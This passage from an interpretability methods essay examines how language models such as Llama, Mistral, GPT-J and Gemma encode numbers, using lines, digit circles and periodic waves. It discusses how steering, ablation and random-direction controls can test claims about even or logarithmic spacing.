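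Measuring distance by output sensitivity also changes what the test measures. An activation path then automatically has the same length as the output path it produces. A model that spaces ages evenly but is less sure about older ones will appear to compress them. If the experimenter instead measures sensitivity by the change in reported age, equal steps are equal in age by definition, so the test cannot fail.

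One way to avoid this is to use different questions for the metric and the score. For example, the experimenter could set the metric by how activations affect answers about which of two people is older, then score the steps by the age the model outputs. Reporting the spacing under more than one metric would also help. On the curve with coordinates x and x², rescaling the axes can give any step ratio between 1 and 6. A ratio that stays close to 1 under several reasonable metrics would therefore be much better evidence of even spacing than a ratio of 1 under only one.

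## Checking that the model uses the direction and stores the quantity on it

Even a careful measurement of spacing along a direction may reveal nothing about how the model represents birth years, because the model may ignore that direction when it answers. The measurement can also mislead if the model doesn't store the quantity along a single line or curve, for example because it stores each digit of a number separately. Experiments on numbers have run into both problems.

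### Steering where the spacing is clearest

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the logarithmic spacing of numbers is clearest in the later layers. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli tested whether the model uses this spacing to compare quantities. Cacioli fitted a probe to the logarithms of 26 numbers and used its weights as the steering direction. Cacioli then steered the model at four doses from 0.25 to 1 while it answered 200 questions about which of two quantities is larger, and compared the change in the probability of an answer with the change from steering along ten random directions.

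The pre-registered version of the test failed. Its questions used plain numerals, which the models compared with at least 97.6% accuracy, so an edit had little room to show an effect. Cacioli then switched to harder questions, such as whether "three dozen" is more than "twenty-eight", which Llama answered correctly 78.6% of the time. The results below come from this exploratory analysis.

| Model and layer | Mean change in probability | Ratio to the effect of random directions |
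|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest spacing) | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 |
| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest spacing) | 0.001 | 2.29 |

The paper reports the effect at Llama's layer 23 as 0.001 in its table but 0.011 in its discussion, against 0.009 for random directions. The effect at layer 23 is about 4% of the effect at layer 5 if the table is right, and about 40% if the discussion is right. In either case, the direction has barely more effect than a random one. Even the effect at layer 5 is small, at less than three percentage points.

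The ratio is not enough by itself. At Mistral's layer 22, the fitted direction had more than twice the effect of a random one, but both effects were negligible. Ten random directions are also too few for a convincing test. Even if the fitted direction has a larger effect than all ten, a rank test cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. With 99 random directions, the p-value could be as low as 0.01.

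The choice of direction is also a weakness. The probe had so few values to fit that it was perfect at every layer, so its fit could not identify the right direction or layer. As a check, Cacioli required the first principal component of the activations to correlate with the logarithm at above 0.80, but the probe's direction can still be far from this component. Suppose activations vary along two uncorrelated axes, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and positions on them correlate with the logarithm at 0.8 and 0.6. A perfect probe weights them in the ratio 0.08 to 0.6, so its direction is 82° away from the first axis.

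### What a null result leaves open

The result at layer 23 is evidence only against the hypothesis that Llama compares quantities by reading this direction at this layer. The model might still read magnitude there along another direction, or through a nonlinear combination of several directions. Cacioli also suggests that the late layers may use the spacing for something else, such as predicting later words.

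The effect of an edit could also depend on its layer. When Zhu and colleagues replaced activations in Mistral-7B during addition, edits at the number tokens had a large effect before layer 14 and little after layer 20. Edits at the last token of the prompt showed the opposite pattern. By the late layers, the model has already copied the relevant information from the number tokens, so an edit at those tokens would come too late, even along a direction that the model had used earlier.

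Measuring the wrong part of the output can also produce a null result. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit arithmetic in Gemma4-12B, a Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They found a 22-dimensional subspace at the last token of the prompt that largely determines the answer. Nine of its dimensions line up with the vectors that the output layer uses to choose a digit, while the other 13 have no direct effect on that layer's output.

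Replacing only the 13 hidden dimensions with those from another problem produced that problem's answer in 3.2% to 6.4% of cases. But when the researchers combined the nine visible dimensions from one number with the hidden dimensions from another that shares its first digit, such as 52 and 57, the probability of the shared first digit stayed at 0.965 and the second digit came from the hidden dimensions in 77.6% of cases. An experimenter who recorded only the next token would have missed this effect on the second digit. A birth-year test that scores only the decade would likewise miss changes to the year within the decade.

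The opposite mistake is to assume that a model calculates with a geometry because it suits the task. Llama-3.1-8B places the months on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it calculates six months after August by adding 6 and 8, not by rotating halfway around the circle. Later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to write 14 and never wrote a month. At the last token, a circle of months appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum in layer 18. Equal steps around that circle would therefore describe how the model represents its answer, not how it calculates it.

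### Removing the direction

Steering tests whether moving along a direction is enough to change the answer. It can succeed even along a direction that plays no part in the model's normal operation, and removing the direction tests for this. If v has length 1 and m is the average position along it, the edit is

h′ = h + (m − v·h)v

One test is to give every activation the same position along v and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model still outputs people's birth years correctly, it must be able to get them from somewhere else.

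*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) provides both kinds of evidence for models trained on synthetic modular arithmetic. The models could still do arithmetic when only the average activation and five selected periodic components were kept, but not when only those five components were removed. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that removing the helix fitted to number activations in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

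Removing directions needs a random comparison, just as steering does. When sums were shown as images in Juan and colleagues' study, swapping the 22-dimensional subspace produced the intended answer 75% of the time. Removing the directions that the output layer reads cut that rate to 0.5%, but removing a random nine-dimensional subspace also cut it, to 34%, so only the difference between 34% and 0.5% is evidence about those particular directions.

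A model may also still perform well after a direction it uses is removed. It may store the same quantity elsewhere, or later layers may compensate for the removal. Zhu and colleagues suspect this kind of compensation in Mistral, because they had to steer several consecutive layers before its answers changed.

### Numbers stored digit by digit

Mistral-7B reads each digit of a number as a separate token. Zhu and colleagues asked it to add 5678 and 1234, then to add 9999 and 1234. They copied the layer 8 activation at a single digit from the second run into the first.

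| Activation replaced | Model's answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 0 |
| First digit, 5 to 9 | 10912 | 4000 |
| Second digit, 6 to 9 | 7212 | 300 |
| Third digit, 7 to 9 | 6932 | 20 |
| Fourth digit, 8 to 9 | 6913 | 1 |
| All four | 11233 | 4321 |

Each replacement changes the sum by the change in that digit times its place value, and the four changes add up to 4321. Copying the activation at the last digit from 9999 changed the answer by only 1, even though a probe can read the whole number from that activation. If the model had used the whole number there, the answer would have changed to 11233. A direction fitted to the whole number at that token could therefore have a high R² and still be nearly irrelevant to the sum.

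This example covers one problem and one layer. The researchers also report that replacing the last digit in early layers had a larger effect than they expected, and that they could not explain why.

Giving each digit its own token encourages a model to store digits separately, but Llama 3 8B seems to do this even though it has a single token for every whole number up to 999. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first noticed this in the model's mistakes. When Llama added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, whereas noise on a number line would mostly produce answers close to the correct sum.

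They then fitted a circular probe for each digit of the number, with digit d placed at an angle of 36d degrees. Together, the probes recovered every digit of a held-out number 91% of the time, while a single circular probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved an activation to the opposite point on one of them, which should change the digit by 5 and turn 375 into 325, for example. They made the edit in layer 3 while the model completed problems such as 375 + 0. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, and about half of its answers were close. A linear edit aimed at a specific number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles clearly affect the output, but the model may also use other codes, since exact answers were uncommon.

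If a model represents the tens and units digits on separate circles, distances between numbers correspond poorly to differences in their values. When the circles have the same radius, 20 is as far from 30 as from 21. The step from 19 to 20 is 1.41 times as long as the step from 20 to 21, because both digits change.

### Numbers stored as waves

A model can also combine several periodic components without representing each digit separately. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a number a using a itself and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period of 2 distinguishes odd from even numbers, and the period of 10 tracks the last digit.

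The researchers replaced GPT-J's activation for a number with several reconstructions and measured how much each raised the logit of the correct sum:

| Replacement | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| Actual activation | 8.34 |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Polynomial with as many terms as the line and circles | 3.09 |

A linear probe is designed to find the line in this code, but the line adds only 0.38 to what the circles achieve. The researchers also tried doing addition on a line alone. The line they fitted to the activations for 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997, but for sums below 100 it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is too large for exact addition. GPT-J's own errors look periodic, with about 74% of its wrong numerical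 answers off by exactly 10.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) later extended these findings to more models in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. Their probes, built from sine waves, recovered numbers with more than 90% accuracy in most layers of six models. When a model made an arithmetic error, the researchers steered its activations toward the wave pattern for the correct answer. At the best steering strength for each case, this fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors.

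However, the waves matter more in some models than in others. Juan and colleagues selected the 11 most wave-like directions in their subspace for Gemma4-12B and recovered only 23% of the full effect. The equivalent figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 84%.

A model can have a periodic pattern in its activations without having a usable periodic code. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in how often each number appears in text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10, but a linear probe could not recover a number's last digit from it better than chance because other variation obscured the periodic signal.

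Digit circles are compatible with the logarithmic distances in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*. The study's plan included a search for waves only if its simpler formulas fitted badly, and they never did. Its numbers were also poorly suited to finding waves, because the last digit varied little except among the smallest numbers. Of the 16 numbers above 10, 15 end in 0 and the other ends in 5.

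### What steady steering looks like in these codes

The table below shows how 23 changes over five equal increases in dose under four simple codes. In the first, the number is a position on a line. In the second, the edit moves that position but leaves a separate record of the last digit unchanged, and the model outputs the number ending in 3 that is nearest to the new position. In the third, the edit rotates the circle for the last digit and leaves the tens digit unchanged. In the fourth, the edit pushes the last digit straight across its circle, toward the 8 on the opposite side.

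| Dose steps | Line only | Line with fixed last digit | Rotating last digit | Push across the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 1 | 27 | 23 | 27 | 23 |
| 2 | 31 | 33 | 21 | 23 |
| 3 | 35 | 33 | 25 | 28 |
| 4 | 39 | 43 | 29 | 28 |
| 5 | 43 | 43 | 23 | 28 |

The second code produces plateaus and jumps of 10, the third wraps around, and the fourth changes only once. An experimenter who assumed a single line would mistake these patterns for logarithmic or otherwise uneven spacing along it.

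Feucht and colleagues saw a form of wraparound in Llama. When they copied the internal result of 6 + 8 from a question about months into an addition problem, the model became more likely to answer either 14 or 114. They suggest the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit when it works with months.

With a periodic code, averaging over starting numbers can also hide the effect of steering. For example, if the model represents the last digit on a circle, an experimenter might steer along the line from the circle's centre toward 5. A dose equal to the circle's radius changes 21 to 23 and 29 to 27, so the average change is zero. At very large doses, both numbers become 25. Plotting the change separately for each starting digit would reveal the pattern.

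Jumps in the model's answer do not prove that the code is periodic, because a readout biased towards certain answers also produces them. The jumps in Karl Popper's birth year along its most orderly direction are not multiples of 10, so a line with a fixed last digit cannot explain them.

### Controls for a spacing test

A comparison with random directions tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. The random directions should match the fitted direction in length and lie where natural activations vary. A direction drawn at random from a 4,096-dimensional space lies mostly outside the few dimensions that carry most of the variation, so the model may barely respond to it, which would make the comparison too easy. Juan and colleagues avoided this by drawing random subspaces from the main axes of variation in natural activations.

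Some directions may only make the model's numerical answers larger, as the side effects reported by Heinzerling and Inui suggest. Asking about unrelated quantities after an edit can reveal this. Rephrasing the question can be even more informative. If an edit adds 20 years to a person's birth year, it should subtract 20 from the model's answer about that person's age in the year 2000. A direction that only makes numbers larger would raise both answers.

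Changing the unit is a similar check. A dose that adds 100 to a town's elevation in metres should add 328 when the question asks for feet. If it adds 100 in both cases, the direction changes the numeral in the answer rather than the elevation. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, mixed units complicated the distances between durations and lengths, and may also have affected the models' answers. Llama and Mistral compared these quantities with 47% to 50% accuracy, no better than chance, but they may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the quantities.

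The numerical change that a dose corresponds to can also depend on the input's format. Juan and colleagues found that the same numerical change shifted Gemma's activations only about 0.65 times as far for problems shown as images as for problems written as text, and in a different direction. A dose calibrated on text would therefore be about 1.5 times as large as it should be for images, even after the experimenter corrected the direction.

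Testing single-token and multi-token numbers separately shows whether a result depends on how the model splits text. In Cacioli's study, 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens in Llama 3, so restricting the analysis to single-token numbers could hardly have changed the result. A better test would compare numbers on both sides of the boundary between one token and two, such as 990 and 1010. For multi-token numbers, the experimenter also has to choose which tokens to edit. Štefánik and colleagues could recover the preceding part of a number from its last token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply for numbers of more than three tokens.

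The main axis of GPT-J's number activations breaks sharply at 100, even though the model has a single token for every number up to 361. A dose calibrated on two-digit numbers may therefore not apply to three-digit ones.

Finally, the output has to remain coherent. When Zhu and colleagues steered layers 0 to 5 of Mistral, the model produced a string of meaningless characters instead of a sum. Steering layers 25 to 30 left the answer unchanged. Levy and Geva multiplied their edit by 19, the largest factor at which Llama still answered with a number, and Feucht and colleagues needed a factor of 10 to steer with periodic components. A badly disrupted model can still write digits, so a numerical answer is a minimal standard. Experimenters should report the share of valid answers at every steering strength and check that the model can still answer questions about the same person that don't involve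 the year.
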